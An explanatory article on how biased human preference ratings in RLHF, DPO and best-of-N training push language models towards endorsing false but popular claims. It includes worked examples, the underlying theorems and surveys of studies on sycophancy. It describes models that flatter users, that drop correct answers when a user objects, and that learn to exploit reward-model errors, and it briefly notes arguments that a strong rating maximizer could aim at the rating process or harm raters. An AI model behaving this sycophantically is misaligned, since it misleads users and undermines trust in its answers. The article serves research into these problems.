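# How feedback from biased raters shapes language models' treatment of accurate but unwelcome claims

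## Raters, reward models and unwelcome claims

Developers train chatbots partly on people's judgements of which answer is better. The people who make these judgements, called raters, may be paid annotators following written instructions or ordinary users clicking a thumbs-up. Their ratings make a model more useful and more pleasant to deal with, but also pass on their beliefs and tastes. This can distort how the model treats accurate but unwelcome claims, which are claims that the best evidence supports but that a given group of raters or users dislikes or disbelieves. A model trained on ratings from people who reject such a claim may learn to cast doubt on it or assert the opposite.

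For example, violent crime in the United States fell by an estimated 4.5% in 2024, according to the FBI (2025). Gallup's *Smaller Majorities Say Crime In U.S. Is Serious, Increasing* reported that in October 2024, 90% of Republicans and 29% of Democrats said the country had more crime than a year earlier.

Suppose a company had asked 100 Republican raters with those beliefs to choose between two equally long and polite answers to the question "Did violent crime go up or down in 2024?" In answer A, it fell by about 4.5%, and in answer B, it rose. The poll recorded only beliefs about crime in general, but if every rater chose the answer closer to their own view, B would win by roughly 90 to 10. The company's records would include the raters' preference for the false answer but not the reason for it.

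Answer A would still have lost with a politically mixed pool of raters, since 64% of all adults told Gallup that crime was up. The party more likely to disbelieve this fact also changes over time. By November 2026, the share of Republicans who saw rising crime had dropped to 35% while the share of Democrats had climbed to 45%, according to Asher (2026), in *Americans’ Perceptions Of Crime Are Starting to Reflect Reality*. Crime had kept falling, but the party in the White House had changed, and people are usually more likely to say crime is rising when the other party holds the presidency.

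Such gaps between evidence and belief are common. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), 93% of a pool of 2,414 US respondents held at least one of six beliefs at odds with the consensus of academic economists. The six included the beliefs that tax cuts pay for themselves and that rent control is beneficial, so they came from more than one political camp.

### From text prediction to a chatbot

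A language model first learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a huge body of text, and in doing so picks up grammar, facts and some reasoning. At this stage it generates documents, and it can continue either a column by a writer alarmed about crime or a table of falling crime rates, because its training text included both.

Post-training is the training that follows pretraining. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, describes the standard sequence, which has the same name as the survey and is usually abbreviated to RLHF. First, people write good responses to a set of prompts, and the model learns to imitate them. But good examples are expensive, and qualities such as tone or politeness have no single correct answer to imitate. Most people find it far easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal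 one, so developers next collect comparisons.

A rater sees a prompt and two or more candidate answers and marks the better one, often on a scale running from a strong preference for one answer to a strong preference for the other. These records are the preference data. Lambert points out in *Preference Data*, a chapter of an online textbook, that developers often reduce the scale to a win or loss before training, and that the winner need not be correct, only preferred to the answer it was compared with. An answer can win because its prose is clearer, its tone is safer, or it expresses a belief the rater shares, and the record looks the same in each case.

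In a real comparison that Liu and colleagues use as their running example, a user asked who the South African president was. One model answered Jacob Zuma. Another answered Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source, and the rater preferred that answer. The rater's belief was correct in this case and is wrong in the crime example, but the training procedure handles both comparisons the same way.

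Developers use the preference data to build a reward model, a second model that scores answers as raters would. Typically they take a language model and replace its final layer with one that outputs a single number. They train it until preferred answers tend to score above rejected ones, by a margin that reflects how reliably they win. Under the usual statistical model, a nine-to-one split becomes a gap of about 2.2. That statistical model also assumes that all raters share one underlying preference, so the reward model learns a single score for each answer, with no record that Republicans and Democrats disagree over crime, for example. It then scores answers to questions that no rater saw. Developers need that ability because people cannot rate everything, but it also means that a quirk in the ratings on one subject can affect scores on others.

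In the last step, optimization, the chatbot writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes the high-scoring kinds more likely. Optimization pressure is how strongly training or selection pushes towards high scores. The reward model imitates the raters imperfectly, and under enough pressure the chatbot will drift towards answers that exploit the reward model's errors. A penalty limits this drift by keeping the chatbot close to its starting point. In the crime example, each round of updates makes answer B somewhat more likely, and no step checks the answers against the crime statistics.

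### DPO and best-of-N

Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model. For each recorded comparison, it adjusts the chatbot directly, raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, measured against the starting model. Liu and colleagues show that DPO has the same goal as the longer procedure, with the reward implicit in the ratio between new and old probabilities. Switching to DPO simplifies the process, but the developer still trains on the same ninety votes for the false answer and loses the separate reward model, which is a convenient place to look for bias.

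Best-of-N selection uses the reward model but doesn't change the chatbot's weights. For each prompt, the system draws N answers, scores them all and returns the highest-scoring one. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) treats a larger N as stronger optimization pressure. If a chatbot answers the crime question correctly 90% of the time and the reward model always scores the false answer higher, the user receives the false answer 10% of the time with one draw and 81% of the time with sixteen, because one false answer among the sixteen is enough to get the highest score. If the chatbot never produces the false answer, no value of N will make the system return it, because selection only chooses among answers the chatbot has produced.

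### How a viewpoint gets in

The crime example illustrates self-agreement, a rater's preference for answers that match the rater's own beliefs. A chatbot trained on those ratings would tend to tell every user that crime rose, even one who had just said, correctly, that it fell.

Raters may instead favour agreement with the user. Someone who knows that crime fell can still choose the answer that agrees with a worried questioner, because it seems kinder or spares them embarrassment. Training on such choices produces sycophancy, which means endorsing a user's stated or implied belief when accuracy or sound judgement speaks against it. Shapira and colleagues stress that this bias does not favour either side of a debate. The same reward model can score "crime rose" higher for one user and "crime fell" higher for the next, so the chatbot will be right with some users only by accident. It is unclear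 how much raters value agreement. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, found that the preference for agreement was weak overall in three public datasets, and often strongest where the user's view had some merit.

When the rater also wrote the question, self-agreement and deference to the user are nearly impossible to tell apart, because the rater's belief is the user's belief. This applies to people who rate answers in their own chats. In a way, it also applied to the crowdworkers behind a widely used Anthropic dataset, who were asked to choose the more helpful answer as if they had written the request. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but did not test, that ratings from the person who asked produce more sycophantic models than ratings from independent judges. Lambert mentions that the two roles are hard to separate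 in practice because a long conversation has to continue in real time, and the person typing is the one available to judge.

The developer's own choices can also bias the ratings, even unintentionally and regardless of individual raters' habits. Viewpoint-filtered feedback means ratings that come mostly from people with one outlook or follow instructions favouring one outlook.

Recruitment can bias a pool of raters. *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lodoen and Orchard, 2025) reports that, in the early years, OpenAI selected raters who agreed with one another and reached 76% agreement, while Anthropic selected for writing skill and saw 63%. These figures are second-hand and describe old models, so they are no guide to present pools. Selecting for agreement is partly quality control, but it also removes dissenters. Even a filter that sounds neutral can change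 the majority view. When Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, dropped the raters who answered most inconsistently, the majority view of whether content was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. This result does not show how often filtering would flip a judgement of fact.

Guidelines can have the same effect without any selection. If a company told its raters to mark down any answer that "minimizes public concern about crime", a hundred well-informed people could follow the rule faithfully and choose answer B.

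*Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues, 2026) draws on an earlier experiment in which Republicans were more likely than Democrats to pick xAI's chatbot Grok, and Democrats were more likely to pick Anthropic's Claude, even when the experimenters paid for accurate answers. If each company trained on its own users' feedback, its raters would therefore lean toward one party. The paper does not predict that this must happen, because companies can balance feedback or pool it across groups. Its own training experiments concern survey opinions.

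### Facts, values and two kinds of error

A good part of the research measures political attitudes rather than accuracy about unwelcome facts, because opinion surveys supply attitudes in bulk and no comparable source exists for such facts. Evidence can settle a factual claim such as "Violent crime fell in 2024", but evidence alone cannot settle a value judgement such as "The government should spend more on police". A chatbot that changes its position on police spending after training has moved towards one public's preferences, which may be a fault, but it has not become less accurate.

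Many claims fall between these extremes. Bhattacharjee and colleagues sort users' assertions into seven classes: valid, partially valid, invalid, unsupported, contested, religious or value-based, and unverifiable (such as a personal experience). Some disputes have to be split into separate claims before they can be classified. The dispute over rent control, for example, includes the empirical question of whether it reduces the supply of housing and the value question of whether protecting current tenants justifies any reduction.

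Evidence about opinions shows that feedback can shift a model's answers, but it doesn't show on its own that feedback would shift them as far on a fact, because the model may already have become confident of the right answer by learning to predict text. In their analysis, Shapira and colleagues find that amplification nearly disappears when the starting model holds to its answer regardless of what the user thinks.

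A chatbot can also get facts wrong in two ways. If violence fell, it can discount that truth by replying that crime figures are disputed and nobody can really say, or it can repeat a falsehood by stating that violence rose. A rater who dislikes the true answer might be content with either reply, and a test that records only outright agreement will miss the vague one. Bhattacharjee and colleagues therefore use a scale that runs from strong challenge to explicit validation, with omission and implicit validation among the steps between.

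The two errors need not rise together. For example, a model might accept 90% of true claims and 20% of false ones before training, then 75% and 5% afterwards. Its discernment, meaning how well it separates true claims from false ones, is unchanged at a gap of 70 points, but it accepts fewer claims of both kinds. Training on one group's beliefs should instead make the model reject more of the true claims that the group dislikes and accept more of the false ones it favours. A study has to measure both errors to distinguish this bias from a general increase in scepticism.

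### The place of human ratings in 2026

Outsiders do not know how much weight human ratings carry in the newest models. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) describes most providers as relying heavily on RLHF and disclosing little about the process. Lambert says in *Lecture 7* of a course on post-training that feedback from AI models has become the default. Price is an obvious reason, since one human comparison costs between $1 and $10 or more, while an AI judgement costs less than a cent. Yet the leading laboratories still treat their human preference data as a competitive advantage, and people still choose much of what AI judges then apply at scale. Both accounts could be right if companies pay for human judgements on difficult cases and use AI for most of the others, a division that some academic work has found to perform best. Both accounts come from outside the companies, and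 neither gives a developer's own figures.

AI judges do not remove the raters' biases. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compared automated scorers with human raters and found that reward models favoured agreeable answers about as much as people did, while language models acting as judges favoured them more. AI judges also need written criteria, which serve much the same purpose as guidelines for human raters. Bhattacharjee and colleagues warn that criteria such as supportiveness or empathy can reward agreement over correction.

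When a program can check an answer, by running code against tests or verifying a mathematical proof, the reward doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. If such a reward favours wrong answers, the checker is badly written. Few unwelcome claims can be checked this way. A developer could build a checker that compares answers about crime with the FBI's tables, but would first have to decide to trust those tables, and Gallup noted in 2024 that Americans, especially Republicans, rated the agency poorly.

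Users' clicks are the least visible source of ratings. Popular chatbots ask people to choose between two replies or click thumbs up or thumbs down. Lambert writes that companies use these choices to train the next model for some products, and only to compare versions for others. As of 2026, no openly released model comes with both its complete human preference data and an account of how its makers collected it, so outsiders cannot check who did the rating.

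## The theory of how rater bias becomes model error

At least in idealized form, reward modelling and optimization have simple formulas that together show how a modest bias among raters can become a large error in the model.

Reward models usually rest on the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each answer a score r, and the chance that one answer beats another depends only on the difference between their scores:

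P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

If A and B have equal scores, each has an even chance of being preferred. The formula can also be reversed to calculate the score difference from the votes, as the natural logarithm of the ratio of A's votes to B's (the log-odds). In the crime example, the votes split 9 to 1, so the difference is ln 9, or about 2.2.

During optimization, the developer rewards high scores and penalizes departures from the base model, which here means the chatbot as it stood before this step. Shapira and colleagues start from a standard result about the best possible trade-off between the two:

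new probability of an answer = base probability × exp(β × r) / Z

Here β is the optimization pressure, and Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. At β = 0 the model is unchanged. As β grows, probability shifts from low-scoring answers to high-scoring ones, although an answer that the base model never gives keeps a probability of zero. Some papers use the same letter for the inverse of this quantity. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) uses beta for the strength of the pull back towards the starting model, so a β of 5 here would be a beta of 0.2 there.

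### A worked example

Suppose a question has one true answer and one false one, and the base model gives the false one 30% of the time. Suppose also that 70% of raters believe the false answer. These raters prefer it in 80% of comparisons, and the other raters prefer it in 10%. The false answer then wins 0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 10% = 59% of all comparisons, which corresponds to log-odds of 0.36.

With only two answers, the optimization formula makes the odds of the false answer after training equal to the base model's odds multiplied by the raters' odds raised to the power β. The base model's odds are 30/70, or 0.43, and the raters' odds are 59/41, or 1.44. At β = 5, the odds after training are about 2.6, so the chatbot gives the false answer about 73% of the time.

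| Believers among raters | Pooled preference for the false answer | Log-odds | False answers at β = 1 | False answers at β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 31% | −0.80 | 16% | 0.8% |
| 50% | 45% | −0.20 | 26% | 14% |
| 70% | 59% | 0.36 | 38% | 73% |
| 100% | 80% | 1.39 | 63% | 99.8% |

The tipping point is 57% believers, where the pooled preference is exactly even and training changes nothing. On either side of it, strong optimization exaggerates the raters' split. A pool with 30% believers nearly eliminates the error, while a pool made up entirely of believers makes it nearly universal, even though believers choose the true answer one time in five.

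The example assumes that the two answers are equally good in every other way, that the reward model fits the pooled votes perfectly, and that optimization reaches the ideal trade-off. The β of 5 is not an estimate for any real chatbot. In practice, optimization falls short of the ideal, and answers differ in length, tone and detail, any of which may matter more to a rater than the belief in question.

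### The covariance theorem and the reward gap

Shapira and colleagues extend this arithmetic to any number of answers. Their first theorem applies to any behaviour that one can flag in an answer, such as endorsing a user's false belief. Optimization changes the frequency of that behaviour by the covariance, across the base model's answers, between the flag and exp(β × r), divided by Z. In other words, the behaviour becomes more common exactly when the answers that show it tend to carry more weight. For a yes-or-no flag, the theorem becomes:

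change = p × (1 − p) × (m₁ − m₀) / Z

In this formula, p is the share of the base model's answers that show the behaviour, m₁ is the average of exp(β × r) among those answers, and m₀ is the same average among the others. In the worked example with 70% believers, the formula gives a rise of 43 percentage points, from 30% to 73%.

Under weak optimization, whether a model comes to endorse a false belief more or less often depends on the reward gap, which is the average score of answers that endorse the belief minus the average score of answers that correct it. If the gap is positive, endorsement becomes more common.

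The reward gap comes only from comparisons between an answer that endorses the belief and one that corrects it. Comparing two endorsements can't raise endorsements as a group above corrections. Shapira and colleagues therefore define a mixed-pair bias statistic, which is the log-odds that raters prefer the endorsement, averaged over all pairs of an endorsement and a correction. When the Bradley-Terry model fits the ratings, this statistic equals the reward gap.

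When the fit is imperfect, the gap can fall below the statistic by at most the average error in the predicted win rates divided by δ(1 − δ), where δ is the smallest distance between any win rate and 0 or 1. If all win rates lie between 10% and 90%, an average error of three percentage points allows a shortfall of up to 0.33. That is nearly as large as the 0.36 tilt in the worked example, so the theorem would guarantee very little about a bias of that size if the model fitted this badly.

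The flag in the paper marks agreement with the user, but the first theorem doesn't require the user to hold any view. If the flag instead marks giving the false answer, the theorem also covers self-agreement in response to a neutral question. The bias need not involve anyone's beliefs. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) is about raters whose judgement shifts under prolonged strain.

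### How much the base model's confidence helps

The factor p × (1 − p) is largest when the base model is equally likely to give either answer and close to zero when it nearly always gives the same one, so a confident base model shows little amplification.

The base model's confidence in a fact protects it much less against a strongly biased pool of raters than against a mildly biased one. In the worked example, the 59% pool multiplies the odds of the false answer by about 6, so an error that the base model makes once in a thousand answers rises only to about six in a thousand. The pool of believers multiplies the odds by 1,024, which raises the same error to about half of all answers.

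### Best-of-N

Best-of-N selection follows a similar theorem, except that the change depends on each answer's rank and not on the size of its lead. The change equals N times the covariance between the flag and U raised to the power N − 1, where U is the fraction of the base model's answers that score no higher than the answer in question.

In the worked example, drawing four answers and keeping the highest-scoring one would produce the false answer 76% of the time, whether 59% or 80% of votes favoured it. If only 49% of votes favoured it, the false answer would appear only when all four draws were false, which happens 0.8% of the time. Real scores vary within each group of answers, so the drop would be more gradual.

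### When a majority for agreement produces a negative gap

Shapira and colleagues prove that the reward gap need not be positive even when raters usually prefer agreement. The bias statistic averages log-odds rather than counting how often raters prefer agreement, so a few strong preferences against agreement can outweigh many weak preferences for it.

Suppose that nine in ten agreeing answers beat corrections 60% of the time, while the tenth flatters the user so grossly that it wins only 1% of the time. Agreement wins 54% of comparisons overall, but its average log-odds of winning are −0.09. The proof covers majorities of any size, though large ones require very lopsided losses. If the ordinary agreeing answers won 80% of the time, the grossly flattering ones would have to lose more than 260,000 comparisons for each one they won.

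Even when the gap is negative, training is only sure to reduce agreement if optimization is weak. If 30% of the base model's answers agree in this example, training reduces agreement only while β is below about 0.1. At β = 5, agreement rises to 75%, because optimization has eliminated the gross flattery and kept the ordinary agreement that raters mildly prefer.

The reverse can happen too. Suppose every agreeing answer scores 1, nine in ten corrections score 0, and the tenth is so clear that it scores 3. The average favours agreement, and at β = 0.5 agreement rises from 30% to 34%. At β = 5 the model gives mostly the highest-scoring corrections, and agreement falls to almost zero. A developer who measured only the average gap would get the direction wrong here at β = 5, as in the previous example.

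In another of the paper's counterexamples, the ratings do not fit the Bradley-Terry model. With four answers, the bias statistic is 0.32 in favour of agreement, but the best-fitting scores have a gap of −0.07. Votes pooled from groups that disagree often do not fit a single set of scores, so this is a practical concern when raters are politically mixed.

### The test on public reward models

The theorems show what follows from a positive gap, but not how common such gaps are. To measure that, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions from existing tests and added pressure from the user. In some prompts, the user suggested an answer, for example by asking whether muscle turns into fat without exercise and hesitantly guessing that it does. In others, the user challenged the chatbot's first reply and asked whether it was sure.

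For each prompt, a chatbot wrote 64 answers when told to support the user and 64 when told to put accuracy first. The researchers scored all of them with three public reward models, each built from human comparisons and ranging from about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the answers written to support the user had the higher average score. This share was similar for all three reward models and slightly higher when the user challenged a reply.

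The reward models favoured correction on most prompts, but not on a large minority. Style may partly explain that minority, because the two instructions could have produced different tones as well as different claims, and the researchers did not control for length or warmth. Some prompts also had no false belief to correct, such as one asking for the chatbot's favourite colour.

The researchers then tested whether the gap predicted behaviour. They divided the prompts by the sign of the gap, had a different chatbot answer them, and used best-of-N to select among its answers. As N grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts with a positive gap and fell on those with a negative gap, as the theory predicts. The researchers used the same reward models to measure the gap and to select answers, so some match was likely. It was not guaranteed, because they measured the gap on one chatbot's instructed answers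 and selected among another's ordinary ones. A chatbot trained with reinforcement learning was also more sycophantic than the version it started from, but this compares only one pair of models.

### A minimal penalty for agreement

If a positive gap causes the drift, a developer could subtract something from the score of every answer that agrees with a false belief. Shapira and colleagues calculate the smallest subtraction that stops agreement from rising above the base model's level:

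penalty = (1/β) × ln(m₁ / m₀), or zero if that is negative

In the worked example with 70% believers, the penalty is 0.36, exactly the raters' log-odds, and the false answer's frequency returns to 30%. The penalty does not change the relative frequencies of answers within each group, so the chatbot can still learn to write a clearer correction. Of the chatbots that meet the limit, the corrected one is closest to the chatbot that uncorrected training would have produced.

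The penalty only keeps the model from getting worse, so a base model that was wrong 30% of the time stays that way. The developer also has to know which prompts contain a false belief and detect agreement reliably. Optimization could exploit a detector's mistakes as it exploits a reward model's. And if a user asks a neutral question, there is no stance to agree with, so the penalty would miss a false answer that raters reward because they believe it. The paper proves that its correction is minimal but doesn't train a model with it, though Papadatos and Freedman had already reduced sycophancy in 2024 by subtracting an agreement signal during best-of-N selection.

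### Should people rate answers to their own questions?

The theorems take the raters' bias as given. To explain it, Shapira and colleagues cite an analysis by Sharma and colleagues, in which raters more often preferred answers that matched the user's beliefs when other qualities were equal. Shapira and colleagues add another possible cause, self-agreement, which is raters' preference for answers that match their own views. This is the basis for their untested "author-coupling" conjecture that models become more sycophantic when people rate answers to their own prompts.

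The worked example shows why it is plausible. Suppose 30% of the public holds the false belief, and one of them asks a question that reveals it. If the asker also rates the answers, the false one wins 80% of the time. At β = 5, training with a reward model that had learned to recognize such prompts would then raise the probability of the false answer above 99%. Independent raters from the same public would prefer the false answer only 31% of the time, and training would reduce its probability to below 1%. But if 70% of the public shared the misconception, training on independent ratings would still raise that probability to 73%. Having someone other than the asker rate the answers therefore helps much less with popular misconceptions than with minority ones.

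Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that users rating replies to their own questions, and Anthropic's role-playing crowdworkers, preferred validating answers more strongly than annotators from five countries did in a third dataset. This comparison only suggests that who wrote the question matters, because the datasets also differ in their topics and instructions, which may explain the whole difference.

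### Learning to predict the rater

An argument older than these theorems holds that a model trained on ratings learns what raters will accept, which is not the same as what is true or good. Cotra (2021), in *Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning*, described one possible result of training as a "Sycophant", a model that performs well because it seeks approval. Eliezer Yudkowsky gave a more drastic version in *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to be fatal, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He argued that raters make regular, predictable errors, so the best predictor of their ratings will also predict those errors, and that a powerful system that perfectly maximized the ratings would kill the raters.

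A neural network can learn to read handwritten digits when wrong labels outnumber correct ones by twenty to one, provided that the correct label is still slightly more common than any single wrong one. This tolerance offers little reassurance about biased raters. In the Bradley-Terry model, random votes pull every preference towards 50% but never across it. If half of the raters in the worked example voted by coin toss, the false answer's share would fall from 59% to 54.5%. Systematic error can push the false answer's share above 50%, and additional ratings from the same people then only make the reward model more certain of the wrong order.

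The theorems support the older argument on this point. Shapira and colleagues assume unlimited ratings and a reward model that can fit anything, yet the full bias remains. Because the bias is in the preferences themselves, a better reward model reproduces it more faithfully.

It is harder to show that a biased score leads to catastrophe. In *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, an online dialogue between Eli Tyre and John Wentworth, Tyre asks why a reward that is slightly off in a predictable direction should be lethal. Wentworth replies that an approximation is harmless if it is roughly right everywhere, but that human ratings are wildly wrong in some situations. The optimization formula partly supports this. Its weights grow exponentially with the score, so at high β even a rare kind of overrated answer can dominate the output. But the formula only reweights answers that the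 base model already gives, and the penalty for straying from that model keeps β finite. For an ordinary chatbot, the result is more false answers on certain questions, which is much less severe than what Yudkowsky concludes about a perfect maximizer.

Wentworth also expects that a model under enough pressure would come to aim at the rating process itself. The theorems can't settle whether it would, because they describe how often a model gives each answer, not how it arrives at that answer. Three chatbots might all reply, incorrectly, that crime rose. One has become wrong about crime, another still has the correct figure but has learned that raters dislike it, and a third has picked up a habit of sounding worried. They would behave differently on a new question or with a new audience, but the theorems treat each prompt separately, so they don't cover what a model carries over from one to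 the next.

### Is the fault in positive preferences?

*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (Cheng, 2026) attributes models' tendency to agree with users to the question raters answer. To decide "Which response is better?", raters must combine accuracy, tone, detail and many other qualities into one choice, and how much each quality matters depends on the others and on the situation. Agreement with the user correlates with perceived quality, so these choices reflect it too, and Cheng argues that no amount of preference data can remove it.

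Cheng would instead ask what is wrong with a response. Someone can check each factual error or contradiction separately, without knowing everything else people want. Each prohibition permanently rules out some responses, so nearly all that remain should eventually be acceptable. Cheng offers no new experiments but cites methods that learn from negative signals. One of them matched standard reinforcement learning on mathematics problems by penalizing wrong solutions without rewarding right ones. Cheng accepts that helpfulness, creativity and tone may still need positive preferences.

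The theorems support only part of this. More ratings from the same pool of raters will not remove a bias, but ratings from a different pool can. In the worked example, when 30% of raters believe the false answer, ordinary positive preferences drive that answer below 1%. The public reward models also favoured correction on most prompts, although they had learned from people choosing the better answer.

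Asking raters to identify errors doesn't remove their beliefs either. When there are only two answers, picking the worse one produces the same record as picking the better one. A rater who believes that crime rose will mark "crime fell" as a factual error, and a pool in which 70% of raters hold that belief would reject the true answer 59% of the time. Penalizing wrong solutions works in mathematics because a checker can identify them. The useful part of Cheng's proposal is the independent check, which would help just as much if it were used to reward correct answers.

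*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) challenges both explanations. It measured how often OLMo 3, an openly documented model with 7 billion parameters, abandoned a correct answer to a factual question when the user objected. DPO training raised the rate from 12% to 32%, although no human rater chose the preferred answers. For about half of the data, the developers simply labelled a large model's answers as preferred and a small model's as rejected. For most of the rest, GPT-4.1 chose the preferred answers.

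The preferred answers agreed with users no more often than the rejected ones (5.9% against 6.4%). When exactly one answer in a pair endorsed a false premise, it was the preferred one only 10.6% of the time. Based on those pairs alone, the bias statistic should have been negative and sycophancy should have fallen. The theorem still holds, because it concerns preferences and behaviour on the same prompt, and the sycophancy appeared in a situation almost absent from the training data. But a developer who checked only the training pairs for a preference for agreement would have missed the problem.

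Blank and colleagues trace the effect to the two models that wrote the answers. The large one gave way to objections 22.5 times as often as the small one, and the student seems to have learned this difference from many examples that each looked harmless. Training on this part of the data alone produced a rate of 35%, and reversing its labels reduced it to 0.6%. A model can therefore become sycophantic even when there is no human approval to predict, at least at this size and on this kind of test.

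The results also fit poorly with Cheng's view of positive preferences. Training on the preferred answers alone produced less than half of DPO's increase. Six other methods that used both preferred and rejected answers did as badly as DPO or worse, including KTO, which Cheng cites as a successful use of negative feedback. Cheng could reply that the rejected answers simply came from a weaker model and had not been identified as errors, so the experiment doesn't show how well training on verified mistakes would work.

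## Measurements of what raters and reward models prefer

Researchers have looked for rater bias in preference data and in the reward models trained on it. Most of this work studies agreement with the user, and much less studies facts that a whole group of raters dislikes.

### The first systematic analysis

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested five assistants: Anthropic's Claude 1.3 and Claude 2, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, and Meta's Llama 2. All five tended to shift their responses towards the user's views. They praised an argument more when the user claimed to like it. When a user credited a famous poem to the wrong poet, the assistants often repeated the mistake, though they could name the right poet if asked. When the user hesitantly suggested a wrong answer to a factual question, accuracy fell by up to 27%. When the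 user objected to an answer and asked "Are you sure?", GPT-4 changed its answer 32% of the time and Claude 1.3 86% of the time.

"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" tested models that are long out of date, but it also looked for the cause of sycophancy in human ratings, and later work still builds on that analysis. The researchers drew 15,000 comparisons from the helpfulness portion of Anthropic's crowdworker dataset. To infer why crowdworkers preferred one reply over another, they had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 features, such as which reply was more truthful, more polite or closer to the user's beliefs. They then used a regression to estimate how much each feature raised or lowered a reply's chance of being preferred when the other features were equal. The regression correctly predicted the preferred reply in 71.3% of new comparisons, about as often as a reward model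 with 52 billion parameters trained on the same data.

No single feature changed a reply's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the strongest features, though an authoritative tone was stronger in some versions of the analysis. Truthful replies were also more likely to be preferred. Between two otherwise equal replies, the one that matched the user's views would therefore be preferred at most about 56% of the time. Optimization can enlarge this edge. With two answers and the β of 5 from the worked example, it would raise the agreeing answer's frequency from 30% to 59%.

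The feature is broader than its name suggests. A user who asks for a vegetarian recipe has stated a preference, so a reply that follows the request also counts as a match. The regression doesn't distinguish agreeing with a true belief from agreeing with a false one.

The researchers therefore ran a more direct test with 266 misconceptions. A user stated each misconception and asked for a comment. One reply agreed convincingly, another corrected the user in a sentence, and a third corrected the user and explained why. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored the agreeing reply above the bare correction 95% of the time. The explained correction usually scored above the agreeing reply, but it lost to that reply 45% of the time on the hardest misconceptions.

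Crowdworkers without internet access also compared the agreeing reply with the explained correction, with five people judging each pair. They tended to choose the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The paper plots these results but gives no percentages in its text, which calls the share choosing the false reply "non-negligible". The crowdworkers had not voiced the misconceptions themselves, so the experiment mainly tested whether people can recognize a persuasive falsehood in a reply to someone else.

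The false replies were unusually persuasive because, for each misconception, the researchers generated 4,096 replies agreeing with it and kept the one that an earlier reward model scored highest. They ranked misconceptions as harder the higher the probability Claude 2 assigned to their being true. "Climate change is a hoax" and "vaccines are dangerous" were among the easiest, while the hardest included the claim that Georgia grows the most peaches in the United States. The 45% figure therefore comes largely from obscure errors and provides little evidence about facts that divide the public.

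### Later audits of agreement

Later work has confirmed that chosen replies are somewhat more agreeable, but the size of the preference varies by dataset. In the three datasets that Bhattacharjee and colleagues graded, the two replies in a pair were most often equally agreeable. When they differed, the chosen reply was more agreeable 59% of the time in both Anthropic's dataset and Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote on replies from different chatbots. In Community Alignment, the five-country dataset, the chosen reply was more agreeable only 52% of the time.

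The preference for agreement sometimes extended to users who were wrong. When users in Chatbot Arena made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, raters chose the more agreeable reply 23 percentage points more often than the less agreeable one. In Community Alignment, the margin was −2 points. As the stakes rose, the margin grew from 8 to 16 points in Chatbot Arena but fell from 13 to 3 in Anthropic's dataset. The paper's main breakdown gives no figure for invalid factual claims, the category that would be most useful for judging how raters treat accurate but unwelcome claims.

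Raters' apparent preference for agreement may partly be a preference for warmth. *ELEPHANT* (2025) examined 1,404 requests for personal advice in three preference datasets. The preferred replies offered more emotional validation and used more indirect language than the rejected ones, but they were no more likely to accept the user's framing of the situation, which is the measured behaviour closest to endorsing a false belief.

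In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, people chose the more sycophantic of two versions of a response only about half the time, while language models acting as judges chose it 75–85% of the time. The human result comes from 100 pairs, all about opinions such as whether modern art is lazy.

Reward models can favour a user's wrong answer even when they otherwise rank the right one first. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five public reward models, four of them at or near the state of the art. For each model, they kept only the questions on which it scored the correct answer highest, then added a suggestion from the user. When the suggestion was wrong, the models favoured it 24% to 63% of the time.

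The researchers also measured agreement with correct suggestions, so discernment can be calculated as the gap between that rate and the rate of agreement with wrong ones. The best of the five reward models, built on an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, sided with 96% of correct suggestions and 24% of wrong ones, a gap of 72 points. One from the Allen Institute for AI sided with nearly all the correct suggestions but also with 58% of the wrong ones, a gap of 41 points. An older one from the OpenAssistant project showed no discernment, siding with 60% of correct suggestions and 63% of wrong ones.

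The reward models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer began with an admission of uncertainty. This bias discourages honest caveats, such as a note that national crime figures are estimates.

### Do ratings record preferences at all?

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that ratings often don't record what people prefer, although these audits treat them as if they do. They draw on decades of survey research, in which people readily answer questions they have no opinion on, or form one on the spot from whatever the wording brings to mind.

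The evidence comes from two datasets in which the same person rated the same or similar material more than once. In PRISM, where people score chatbot replies, one rater scored an identical reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 at different times. In PluriHarms, where people score how harmful a request is from 0 to 100, one rater gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to the same request in different technical language. When the same person scored two requests with the same meaning, the scores differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases.

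The researchers then classified 44 cases in which a PRISM rater had given identical material scores at least 15 points apart. They judged that in 57% of these cases, including the greeting, there was nothing to have a preference about. In another 32%, the rater seemed to have constructed a preference on the spot. One person scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and later at 54, perhaps because it first looked balanced and then evasive. Most of the rest looked like misreadings. These percentages describe only inconsistent ratings, so they don't show how common each problem is among ratings in general.

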